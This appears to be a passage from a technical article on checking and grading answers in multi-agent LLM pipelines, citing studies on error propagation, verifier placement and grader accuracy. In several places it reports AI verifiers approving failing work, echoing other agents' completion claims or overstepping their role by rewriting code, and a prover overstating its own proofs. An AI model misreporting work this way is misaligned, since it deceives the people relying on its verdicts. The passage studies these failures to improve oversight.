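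Showing the problem to every later stage raised the share retained from 0.23–0.67 to 0.69–0.96. Llama's high figures are misleading because its strict pipeline solved only 24 of the 120 problems even without the fault, so there were few correct answers for the fault to remove.

In these results, every problem entered the second stage with a fault, so a = 0 and the final accuracy equals the combined repair rate of the three later stages. That rate was 13% to 21% under strict handoffs and 37% to 60% with the original problem visible.

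Blanked-out copies of the problem again ruled out an effect of longer prompts, since the share retained was only 0.22 to 0.37 with every word blank. On Qwen3-14B, the share was 0.22 with no words visible, 0.27 with a quarter, 0.43 with half, 0.56 with three quarters and 0.69 with all of them. Showing half the words recovered 45% of the difference between a blank copy and a full one. In the team's experiments without a fault, showing half the problem had recovered almost nothing, so the value of an incomplete copy varies.

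Most of the improvement came from showing the problem to the stage that received the faulty message. This alone raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 20.8% to 53.3% and used 6.5% more tokens. Also showing the problem to the next stage raised accuracy to 60.0%, and including the last stage made no further difference. On Llama, the gains were spread more evenly over the three stages.

A false message can mislead a model even when the original problem is in view. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 79.2% when a neutral line replaced the faulty message and the problem stayed visible. Other models behaved differently. Qwen3-14B, for example, did no better with the neutral line, and its accuracy fell to 40.8% when meaningless filler of the same length replaced the message.

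### Passing on the full history

Many agent frameworks give each stage the whole conversation instead of only the last message. Bu and colleagues tested this by passing on the output of every earlier stage, but not the original problem. With the fault present, the four models scored 21.7%, 17.5%, 17.5% and 6.7%. None did much better than in the strict pipeline, and Llama did worse. The history contained the false value, so the later stages received it again. Adding the original problem to the history raised the share retained to between 0.66 and 0.71.

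In the earlier study, a complete record helped agents that took over unfinished work, but nobody had planted an error in that record. When the record does contain an error, more context is useful if it includes information that doesn't depend on that error.

Re-grounding does not work on every task either. On a task that involved following directions across a grid, three of the four models retained less than a quarter of their accuracy even when every later stage could see the problem. Tasks with yes-or-no answers lost much less accuracy to begin with. The position of the fault also matters, but accuracy does not change steadily from one stage to the next. On Qwen3-14B under strict handoffs, accuracy was 20.8%, 20.0%, 32.5% and 1.7% when the fault came after the first, second, third and fourth stage, respectively. A fault after the last stage does the most damage because no later stage can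 repair it.

### An inspector with and without the problem

Adding a reviewer is a common response to such errors. Bu and colleagues tested two versions of an extra "inspector" stage, one that could see the original problem and a blind one that could not. The table also includes scores for the same model solving each problem directly in a single call. The scores without an inspector differ slightly from those above because the team reran the pipeline.

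| Model | Fault, no inspector (%) | Fault, blind inspector (%) | Fault, inspector with problem (%) | No fault, no inspector (%) | No fault, blind inspector (%) | Single call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 77.5 | 66.7 | 69.2 | 81.7 |
| Phi-4 | 18.3 | 17.5 | 78.3 | 82.5 | 63.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 | 5.8 | 41.7 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 51.7 |

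The blind inspector repaired almost nothing. On both Qwen models, it changed no results on faulty problems. It also harmed pipelines that had no fault. On Phi-4, it caused a net loss of 23 of 99 correct answers in these pipelines, which implies a harm rate of at least 23%.

Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with an inspector that saw the problem than with one that did not. The inspector may not account for all of this gain. The label on the matching run without a fault indicates four re-grounded stages, so the other later stages probably saw the problem too. The gain was smaller, at 5 to 22 points, over the pipeline that re-grounded all three later stages and had no inspector.

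The inspector's scores are close to those of the single call on three of the models. The inspector probably made many of its repairs by ignoring the faulty message and solving the problem again, as any agent that has the original problem can do. If so, its repair rate is limited by how well the model solves the problem in one call, and a grader based on a stronger or different model would help more.

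Even without a fault, neither pipeline clearly beat a single call on any model. The strict four-stage pipeline scored 27, 13 and 32 points lower on three models, and its six-point lead on Phi-4 could be chance. A shorter pipeline, with stages for understanding the problem, solving it and formatting the answer, most resembles a restater followed by a solver. It scored within five points of a single call on every model, and none of those differences was statistically clear.

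The shorter pipeline was no more robust to a fault. With a fault, it kept 4% to 23% of its accuracy under strict handoffs, and 29% to 65% when the later stages had access to the problem. A pipeline can therefore be as accurate as a single call on clean inputs and still depend heavily on its first message.

The study used small models with extended reasoning switched off and tested only one kind of fault. The team fixed its analysis plan after seeing the main accuracy figures, and the plan did not cover the comparisons with the inspector, the full history and the single call. Chance is still unlikely to explain the largest effects. When the team repeated a set of runs, no score changed by more than four problems out of 120, whereas letting the inspector see the problem changed the outcome on at least 43.

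### How later stages hide an error

GSM-Hard answers are single numbers, so a wrong one remains easy to compare with the right one. In a written analysis, each stage may also change the error's form. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied this with four agents that analysed company accounts. A Researcher extracted figures, an Analyst calculated ratios and changes, a Writer turned them into prose, and a Reviewer checked the text for consistency without access to the source documents.

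The team used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of financial questions with known answers. A program planted 346 wrong figures in the Researcher's output, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. In one example, a company's cost of goods sold becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the Writer attributes the increase to supply problems, and the Reviewer approves the argument, which is internally consistent.

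Two detectors then checked the output of every stage. One was GPT-4o, which had no reference values and could only judge whether a figure looked suspicious. The other was a program that compared the figures with known values.

| Output examined | GPT-4o found the error (%) | Program found the error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0 | 91.9 |
| Analyst | 60.4 | 73.1 |
| Writer | 53.2 | 65.0 |
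| Reviewer | 50.9 | 67.1 |

For 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%), neither detector found the error in the final output. Detection declined mostly when the Analyst and the Writer changed the form of the figures, while the Reviewer's edits made little difference.

The decline probably overstates how well the errors were hidden. The percentages are shares of all 346 planted figures, including any that a later agent dropped from the text. In a second experiment, with a different model and no checks, 92.2% of the planted figures were present after the Analyst and 65.9% after the Writer. If the first pipeline dropped figures at a similar rate, some of the missed errors were no longer in the text. The detection rates also don't account for false alarms, so a detector that flagged every number would score 100%.

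A stronger model found more errors at the start, but it was still guessing from plausibility. Qwen3.5-397B, the best model tested on the Researcher's output, found 87.0% of the errors. It caught 98% of the altered percentages and 86% of the altered dollar amounts, which are harder to judge without the accounts. The heater's wrong answer of 335 s is just as hard to spot by plausibility, because it is a believable time to heat two litres of water.

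### Was it the timing of the checks?

Singh and Pawar's second experiment compared the pipeline with no checks, with a check after the last agent, and with a check at each of the three handoffs.

| Result | No checks | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the final report (%) | 60.7 | 58.4 | 16.2 |
| Reports with none of the planted errors (%) | 18.6 | 20.0 | 68.6 |
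| Internal consistency (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar's conclusion that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens at all is broader than the experiment supports, because the two kinds of check differed in more than timing. A check at a handoff marked the wrong figure and gave the next agent a replacement. The end check could detect errors but not correct them, so it could not reduce the number left in the report. The 2.3-point difference between the end check and no checks must therefore come from variation between runs. Most of the 42-point advantage of the handoff checks may reflect correction rather than timing. A fair comparison would let the end check replace the wrong figures or send the report back, but nobody ran that version.

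The checks also used better information than a live pipeline usually has. In the detection experiment, the program compared each output with FinanceBench's answers, extracts from the source documents, and the Researcher's text before errors were added. The handoff checks also relied on reference values. A live pipeline has no clean copy of a faulty message. It may have the source documents, which could confirm a figure the Researcher copied, but they may not contain the ratios and changes the Analyst calculated from that figure.

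Within those limits, the first handoff was the most useful place to check. The first check flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, and all three together flagged 76.9%. The third flagged only 10.7%, which Singh and Pawar take to mean that nearly 90% of errors had become almost impossible to recover. But the earlier checks had already removed most of the errors, and only 24.6% were still present after the Writer. If everything the third check flagged was among these, it caught more than 40% of them.

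Multiplying the checks' individual miss rates also fails to predict their combined effect. The three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors, which multiply to 10.6%, but 16.2% of the errors reached the final report. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to figures that agents had rounded or reformatted. The checks also tended to miss the same errors. More than twice the predicted share, 23.1%, got past all three checks, and later agents then dropped or changed some of those figures even though no check had flagged them.

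A correct verdict did not always produce a correct report. The checks intervened 266 times and wrongly rejected a figure only once, but in 87 of the 266 cases the next agent removed the wrong figure without replacing it with the right one. These missing figures help explain the lower consistency scores, which do not measure accuracy and can favour a fluent report based on a false figure.

### Where to place the checks

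The following rules apply these findings to the heater that is rated at 230 V and runs on 115 V.

1. **Check the restatement before the solver receives it.** The original problem is available at this point as a reference, so a missing 115 V is easy to find. Once the solver has returned 335 s, finding the error requires a new calculation from the original. Suppose a check repairs 70% of faulty restatements and spoils 1% of faithful ones. It raises the share of faithful restatements from 0.90 to 0.961, and with the solver and grader from the start of this section, final accuracy rises from 0.846 to 0.881.

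The gain shrinks from 6.1 points to 3.5 because each later stage multiplies a difference in its input by 1 − h − r (0.85 for the solver and 0.67 for the grader). An early check is therefore not automatically more worthwhile than a late one, but it is when it is easier to do or more accurate, as a comparison with the original usually is.

2. **Check each calculation as the solver writes it.** If the solver writes 1,500 × (115/230)² = 750, a program can evaluate the left side, get 375 and stop the error before it reaches the heating time. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that does this while the model is still writing. It keeps the text up to the faulty line, discards what follows and adds a short note with the values of the two sides. The note does not supply the correct derivation, so the model has to redo the step itself. Such a check cannot find a wrong formula. A solver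 that assumes power is proportional to voltage writes 1,500 × (115/230) = 750, which is correct arithmetic.

3. **Give the last check the original problem.** The grader needs it to find a wrong formula or a restatement error that the first check missed. It should examine the exact text that the user will receive, because a formatting stage could still turn 22.3 minutes into 23.2.

4. **Make a failed check lead to a repair.** When the supply voltage turns out to be missing, a program should return the problem for repair and discard the faulty restatement, along with the 1,500 W and the 335 s that the solver derived from it. A note that "the supply is 115 V" may not be enough if the old results stay in the conversation. When the correct value is known, the program should insert it instead of asking the next agent to do so.

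5. **Limit the grader's power to rewrite answers.** With r = 0.30 and h = 0.03, the grader should rewrite answers only if the solver is right less than 91% of the time on similar problems. Above that level, it can report an objection and leave the answer alone until a program or a fresh solution from the original problem confirms the error. The fresh solution should not include the first answer, since a false value can influence an agent that also has the full problem.

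6. **Test the checks on sound work as well as planted errors.** Besides planting errors in the restatement, a team can halve the power instead of quartering it or change the final time, and count how many of these errors the pipeline repairs. It should then run the same checks on correct restatements and answers to see how many they spoil. The blind inspector on Phi-4 would have looked merely useless in a test with planted errors alone, but without a fault it cost the pipeline almost a fifth of all its problems.

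## Grading an answer without a key

A grader without an answer key can check an answer against the problem's conditions, the laws of the subject, or a second attempt at a solution. Each check misses some kinds of error, and most of the checks require the original problem.

### What each check catches

Two wrong answers to the heater problem show the differences. One, 335 s, comes from a restatement that omits the 115 V supply. The other, 670 s, comes from a solver that had a complete restatement but assumed that power is proportional to voltage.

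| Check | 335 s, grader sees the original | 335 s, grader sees only the restatement | 670 s, grader sees either text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify each step | Caught: 1,500 W is the power at 230 V | Missed | Caught if the grader questions the power formula |
| Units | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Limiting cases | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Substitution back into the problem | Caught | Missed | Caught |
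| Independent second solution | Caught: 1,340 s | Missed: 335 s again | Caught, unless the second solver makes the same mistake |

Checking the units misses both errors because a ratio of two voltages has no unit, whether or not the solver squares it. The check does catch the mistake when a solver divides 502,320 J by 0.375 kW and reports 1,339,520 s, because a joule per kilowatt is a thousandth of a second.

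A limiting case is a version of the problem simple enough to judge at a glance. At its rated 230 V, the heater takes 335 s, so at 115 V it must take longer. That rules out an answer of 335 s for 115 V, but not 670 s. The solver's faulty formula passes such checks because it also gives 335 s at 230 V, and an ever longer time as the voltage approaches zero.

To check an answer by substitution, the grader assumes it is true and works back to the stated conditions. Heating the water in 670 s takes 750 W. A heater that delivers 750 W at 115 V has a resistance of V²/P = 115²/750 = 17.6 Ω, but the rating of 1,500 W at 230 V implies 230²/1,500 = 35.3 Ω. The resistance is constant in this problem, so 670 s must be wrong. The check works only if the grader uses every condition. If it only multiplies 750 W by 670 s, it gets the required energy and accepts the answer.

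A grader that sees only the faulty restatement cannot detect that 335 s is wrong with any of the five checks. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves more generally that an agent can be sure of acting correctly only if some action is right in every situation that fits its information. The restatement fits both a heater running on 230 V, for which 335 s should pass, and one running on 115 V, for which it should fail. Agents that all have the same restatement gain no information by discussing it. In one of Heng's experiments, a model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the deciding event. With the event hidden, it solved 12 to 17, about what guessing would give, even with more reasoning, reviewers or votes. Adding one sentence that described the event brought the score back to 40.

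How much a grader helps also depends on the subject. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested graders on nine benchmarks and found that they helped most with logic puzzles and mathematics. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, whereas confirming a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. The heater problem falls in between, because substitution is only arithmetic but the grader has to know that power varies with the square of the voltage.

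### When the grader solves the problem too

Solving the problem a second time is the most general of these checks, but its value depends on whether the second solver gets the right answer. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judge models answered each question themselves and then used their own answer as a reference. They caught far more wrong answers on questions they could answer, but their judgements became less accurate on questions they got wrong, because they were comparing answers with a faulty reference.

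A false reference solution can mislead even a good grader. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested how models mark school and textbook physics answers with no solution, with the official one, and with a deliberately false one. GPT-5.2's marks were off by an average of 13.1% of the available marks without a solution and 8.3% with the official one. With the false solution, the models sometimes gave almost no marks to correct answers that differed from it.

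When two solutions disagree, at least one is wrong, and substituting both back into the problem can often show which. Rejecting the first answer after every disagreement would mean rejecting a correct answer whenever only the second solver is wrong.

A reference answer also cannot replace the source text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well judges could pick out sentences that were incorrect according to a source article. A judge with a reference answer but no article scored 0.552, no better than a judge with neither (0.565). Giving the reference answer to a judge that already had the article raised the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%.

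### How often verifiers approve failing work

TeamBench, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, measures how well graders do with the full requirements but no key. Operating-system permissions prevent the Executor from reading the full requirements, the Planner from changing files or running commands, and the Verifier from running tests. The Verifier therefore judges the work from the requirements, the finished files and the Executor's test logs. A deterministic checker, which the agents cannot see, then tests the submission.

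The team tested all 27 ways of assigning three models to the three roles, running each combination three times on 25 tasks. Of these 2,025 runs, 1,083 produced both a verdict from the Verifier and a result from the checker. In those runs, the Verifiers approved 384 of the 778 submissions that failed the checker, or 49.4% (95% confidence interval 45.9% to 52.9%). They rejected only 20 of the 305 that passed.

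| Verifier | Verdicts | False acceptance (%) | False rejection (%) | Correct among all submissions (%) | Correct among approved submissions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 60.1 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 199 | 77.0 | 18.6 | 43.2 | 44.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 36.3 | 3.3 | 21.9 | 42.7 |
| All three | 1,083 | 49.4 | 6.6 | 28.2 | 42.6 |

Lu and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns verifier gain. It estimates how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the grader accepted an answer. The gain is 20.8 points for GPT-5.4 Mini but 1.4 points for Gemini-3 Flash, so Gemini-3 Flash's approval is almost no evidence that an answer is correct.

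The other 942 runs lacked a verdict because of software errors, timeouts or a Verifier that had not finished. If each missing verdict counts as a rejection, the false-acceptance rate falls to 22.3% (384 of 1,720), but this calculation counts all 942 submissions as failing, although some may have been correct. The lower rate suits a pipeline that withholds any answer without a verdict, but such a pipeline would return nothing in 47% of runs. The 49.4% figure is a better measure of the verdicts themselves.

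Some apparent false acceptances could be faults in the checker. On 57 tasks that passed an audit of the checker, the false acceptance rate was lower but still high, at 38.7%.

When Kim and colleagues examined the 384 false acceptances, they found three recurring patterns:

- **Optimistic verdicts:** The Verifier approved the work without looking at the Executor's evidence. This was most common with Claude Haiku 4.5.
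- **Echoed claims:** The Verifier repeated the Executor's statement that the work was complete without comparing it with the requirements. Gemini-3 Flash did this most often.
- **Rewriting:** The Verifier tried to edit the code instead of judging it. In a separate comparison, this happened 256 times when only the prompts separated the roles and 72 times when permissions enforced the separation.

People can be just as lenient. In a small study with people in all three roles, all 11 teams declared their work complete, but the checker did not confirm any team's work. Some teams may have been correct, because the researchers could not fully reproduce one of the tests when regrading.

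The Verifiers also had to notice omissions. In 792 runs on 15 tasks, the Planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the Executor's commands and their output. On average, the Executor's work contained 21% of the critical terms that the Planner had passed on. These figures are minimums, because an Executor can meet a requirement without repeating its wording. Even so, a Verifier that reads only the submitted work will not see a requirement that the Executor ignored. It has to go through the requirements and look for evidence of each.

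### Does adding a Verifier help?

To measure what each role contributes, Kim and colleagues ran 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash in every role and scored each submission by the share of the checker's tests it passed. The full team averaged 0.5 points more than a single agent with full access, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the Planner raised the score by 2.4 points, but removing the Verifier raised it by 5.5.

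The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. On the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, the team gained 15.7 points, and on the next fifth it gained 8.8. On the remaining three fifths, it lost between 6.8 and 10.1 points.

The team did better on one task involving a program written in several languages, with conflicting file layouts. The Planner relayed which layout was correct, the Verifier rejected two faulty attempts, and the team scored full marks, compared with 45% for the single agent. On a bug in Django, a toolkit for websites, the Verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard. The Executor's change broke a test that had previously passed, and the team scored 25%, compared with 33% without a Verifier.

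Some of this pattern is probably a statistical effect. The study used the same single-agent scores to sort the tasks and to calculate the team's gain. An unluckily low score would put a task in the lowest group and also inflate the team's gain on it, while a lucky score would do the reverse. Sorting the tasks by a separate set of single-agent runs would remove this effect.

Heng reanalysed other TeamBench runs, covering six models and 28 tasks, and found the Verifier more helpful. Removing it lowered the share of tasks that passed every test by 11 to 12 percentage points, and removing the Planner lowered it by 11 to 14. The results may conflict partly because of the models used, since Gemini-3 Flash is the most lenient Verifier in the table above. The measures also differ. Sending work back may lead to some nearly finished submissions being completed and others being spoiled, which could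 raise the number of full passes while lowering the average score.

The sign-off requirement complicates these comparisons. By default, the checker fails any run that doesn't end with a file recording the verdict, and single agents often do the work but never write the file. Under this rule, the team passes 35.4% of tasks and a single agent with the full requirements passes 15.9%. When Heng counted runs that failed only the sign-off as passes, the figures became 36.0% and 31.1%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The rule may also exaggerate the Verifier's value, because a team without a Verifier has no agent assigned to write the file.

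Heng calls the comparison descriptive, because removing a role also removes the computation it would have used. The two analyses together do not settle whether a Verifier helps in general. A team that tests its own pipeline without the grader should count missing sign-offs separately from wrong answers.

### Grading the same answer several times

Huang and Yang accept an answer only if it passes several checks. This method works much less well if the grader misses the same errors each time.

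Suppose 30% of a solver's answers are correct, and the grader has a false-acceptance rate of 0.494 and a false-rejection rate of 0.19. The first rate is the average for TeamBench's Verifiers, and the second is close to the worst of the three. Out of 1,000 answers, one pass accepts

300 × 0.81 = 243 correct answers and 700 × 0.494 ≈ 346 wrong ones,

so 41% of the accepted answers are correct. If five passes err independently, they accept

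300 × 0.81⁵ ≈ 105 correct answers and 700 × 0.494⁵ ≈ 21 wrong ones,

which makes 84% correct.

Now suppose that a quarter of the wrong answers fool the grader every time. To keep the overall rate at 0.494, the other three quarters must each have a 0.325 chance of passing, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.325 ≈ 0.494. Five passes then accept

700 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.325⁵) ≈ 177 wrong answers.

The extra passes accept only 105 correct answers, so 37% of the accepted answers are correct, which is worse than with a single pass. Each added pass rejects more correct answers, but none can remove the 175 wrong answers that always get through.

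| Grading | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct among accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 243 | 346 | 41 |
| Five independent passes | 105 | 21 | 84 |
| Five passes, with a quarter of wrong answers always accepted | 105 | 177 | 37 |

With the average false-rejection rate of 6.6%, the last column becomes 45%, 91% and 55%. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that judges sometimes reject correct competition solutions with unusual notation or derivations, and these false rejections may well repeat on every pass. If the grader always rejected the same 19% of correct answers, the last row of the table would have 243 correct answers instead of 105, and 58% of the accepted answers would be correct.

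Huang and Yang expect that a few more runs would very likely catch a critical error that their verifier missed, but that holds only for errors missed by chance. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) makes the same distinction for graders that give scores. Averaging several runs reduces random error but leaves systematic error unchanged.

Before choosing the number of passes, a team can measure how much of the grader's error is systematic. It collects wrong answers to problems with known keys, runs the grader five times on each, and counts how many answers the grader accepts every time. If errors were independent and the false-acceptance rate were 0.494, the grader would accept about 3% of the wrong answers all five times. If it accepts 25%, further passes with the same grader will mostly add little.

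Taking a majority vote over several grading passes catches fewer wrong answers than rejecting an answer after any one objection. If a grader catches a wrong answer 50.6% of the time and its passes are independent, a majority vote of five passes catches it 51% of the time, while rejecting after any one objection catches it 97% of the time. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that voting made almost no difference on olympiad proofs, whereas rejecting a proof after any objection improved error detection.

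Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini making up to seven checks on each of 1,000 proofs, the false-acceptance rate fell from about 34% with a single check to 18%, but the false-rejection rate rose from 8% to 15%.

Many of those apparent false rejections were correct, and the human labels were wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed samples of them and found real critical errors in 8 of 10 answers rejected by Gemini 3 Pro, 9 of 20 rejected by GPT-5 and 10 of 20 rejected by GPT-5-mini. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections had no basis. Rejecting an answer on any single objection therefore requires a grader that rarely raises false ones.

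Inside a solving loop, the progressive method's closer reading also worked better than repeated checks of the whole proof. On the six problems of IMO 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points without a verifier, 17 with 12 whole-proof checks per round, and 22 with the progressive method. The progressive method used a quarter fewer tokens than the 12 repeated checks. These are single results on six problems, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

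### Errors that the solver and grader share

A grader is most likely to miss an error repeatedly when it shares the solver's misconception. If both assume power is proportional to voltage, the grader will find nothing wrong with an answer of 670 s, however often it checks.

Lu and colleagues tested this by having models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters grade their own answers, those of related models and those of other families. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate graders. They were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Verifier gain was smallest when a model graded itself and largest across families. Across pairs of different models, graders accepted wrong answers more often when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own.

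Self-grading may also add so little because strong reasoning models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. These checks may leave few errors that the same model can find by checking again.

*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that every verifier was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how hard each solver's errors were to spot. The adjustment for leniency matters because a lenient verifier could accept many wrong answers from every source, so a high rate of accepting its own errors does not by itself show a shared blind spot.

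The evidence from hard mathematics is less clear. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may be harder to find. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly every step correct, whichever model had written it.

A grader from another company may still share the solver's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when judges chose between pairs of responses, their errors were about as correlated across providers as within the same provider. These results may conflict because the tasks differ. A grader from a different model family is a sensible first choice, but the repeated-pass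 test on known wrong answers is a better guide than the company's name.

Graders also need to work without seeing one another's verdicts. In the TeamBench audit, Kim and colleagues had three models judge the same 285 submissions twice, once with the checker's verdict in the prompt and once without it. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement was 0.74 with the verdict and 0.07 without it. Nearly all of their apparent consensus came from the verdict they had seen. In a pipeline, a grader that reads an earlier grader's approval may repeat it instead of checking the answer independently.

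### Training a grader and checking its reports

Training can make a grader stricter than a prompt alone does. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a verifier that lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs in the same way, and training rewarded the verifier by

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

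A verifier that scores a bad proof 0 gets this reward in full, even if the faults it lists do not exist. A list of invented faults would be useless in a loop, where the solver has to act on it.

The team therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge the verifier's reports. It checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing faults lowered the reward even when the score was correct. The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Those ratings come from the meta-verifier, which also supplied the reward, so they may overstate the improvement.

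The model that writes the proofs had the usual weakness. When asked to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find a flaw. The team changed this by rewarding honest self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score depends on how close the model's score for its own proof is to the verifier's, and on the meta-verifier's rating of the model's analysis. For a proof with a fatal flaw, the model earns 0.24 by reporting the flaw accurately and nothing by claiming the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by repairing a flawed proof or, if it can't, by reporting the flaw accurately.

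As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. The team had the verifier examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every report of a fault. A proof received the lowest score if enough confirmed reports agreed on that score, and a score of 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no faults. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

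For the hardest problems, the finished model both wrote and graded the proofs. It started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. It scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. This result shows that a model can usefully grade its own work after being trained to do so, although the amount of computation also contributed.

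Across the Putnam and two olympiads, experts judged 20 of 24 problems fully solved, and each of those proofs had passed all 64 checks. On the other four, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. Four problems are too few to show how often a wrong proof would pass all 64 checks.

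## Comparing the answer with a known correct one

A program can usually tell whether an answer matches the key. The difficulty is that one correct answer can take many forms.

### The procedure in order

Each step settles the cases it can and leaves the rest to a later one.

1. **Extract the final answer.** The solver should end with a marked line that holds only its answer, and the program should read only that line. Taking the last number in the text is unreliable. A solver that ends with "four times as long as the 335 s at full voltage" has solved the heater problem, but the last number is 335. If the marked line is missing, the program should record the answer as unreadable instead of wrong, because a formatting fault needs a different repair.

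2. **Normalise notation and units.** The program turns "1,340", "1340" and "1.34 × 10³" into one number and converts every time to one unit. The heater problem lets the solver choose the unit, so a bare "22.3" is incomplete.

3. **Compare numbers within a tolerance.** The usual rule passes an answer x against a key k if |x − k| ≤ t|k|, where t is the tolerance, such as 0.05 for 5%. A key of zero needs a fixed margin instead, because any percentage of zero is zero. Temperatures need care too, since 20 °C and 22 °C differ by 10% in Celsius but by 0.7% in kelvin.

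4. **Test formulas for equivalence.** A computer algebra system subtracts one formula from the other and tries to simplify the result to zero. If it can't, the program can evaluate both formulas at random values of their variables. One clear difference proves that they differ, and repeated agreement is strong evidence that they match. The values should cover the whole range the problem allows, because √(x²) equals x only when x is not negative.

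5. **Run code against tests.** Suppose the solver has to write a program for the heating time. A test at the rated voltage would pass a program that wrongly makes power proportional to voltage, while a test at half the voltage would expose it. The solver must not be able to alter the tests or the verdict. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) let the model work in one container and check its formal proof in another. Only the text of the proof passes between them.

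6. **Use a model as judge for the rest.** The judge receives the problem, the key and the extracted answer. It handles differences in names, sign conventions and wording that a program cannot resolve.

A case from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* shows why the comparison needs the problem text. The problem was to find the force between the ends of a polymer at small extensions. The answer key gave a linear law without a sign. The model returned a longer formula with an exponential factor and a minus sign for attraction, along with its linear form for small extensions. The longer formula is not algebraically equal to the key, but they agree in the limit the problem specifies.

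The same audit found that rule-based graders often fail at the fourth step. PHYBench's grader, which measures the distance between two expressions, gave no credit to P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity in a different form, √6P/18. Physicists attributed the rejections to grader error on 40 of the 56 PHYBench questions where the grader had rejected every attempt. The figures were 48 of 74 on PRISM-Physics, which also uses fixed rules, but only 3 of 22 on UGPhysics, which adds a model as judge. The three benchmarks contain different questions, so the model judge may not explain the whole difference.

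### Four replies to the heater problem

The key for the heater problem is 22.3 minutes. The table applies three tolerances to four possible replies.

| Reply | In minutes | Difference from the key (%) | 5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 0.1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1340 s | 22.33 | 0.15 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 22 min | 22.00 | 1.3 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.37 h | 22.20 | 0.45 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
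| 335 s | 5.58 | 75 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A 1% tolerance rejects "22 min", although that is the correct time rounded to two significant figures, the precision to which the heater's power and the mass of water are given. A 0.1% tolerance also rejects 1340 s, because the key has been rounded. The unrounded time is 22.325 minutes, which differs from 1340 s by only 0.04%, so a team should store its keys unrounded.

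A wide tolerance also passes some mistakes. A solver that misreads the starting temperature as 22 °C gets 1,295 s, which is 3.3% too low and passes at a 5% tolerance. To choose a tolerance, a team can calculate the answers that likely mistakes would give and set the limit below the smallest difference that matters. The mistakes with the heater's voltage give 84 s, 335 s and 670 s, all at least 50% too low, so a 5% tolerance easily rejects them.

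### Two graders in use

Lee and colleagues built a grader of this kind for Reasoning With a Star, the solar physics questions on which they compared team designs. Each of the 158 questions has a label for its answer type: 38 answers are numbers, 52 are formulas and 68 are text. A program checks that numbers fall within an error bound and have the correct units. It tests formulas with a computer algebra library such as SymPy.

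If the program finds a mismatch, two agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro take over. The parser extracts the final answer from both the reply and the key, ignores the reasoning, and puts them into the same notation and units. The judge then applies a rule for the type of answer:

- **Numbers** match if they agree within 5% or become equal after a conversion of units.
- **Formulas** match if they are algebraically the same, allowing for sign conventions.
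- **Text** matches only if it has strictly the same meaning.

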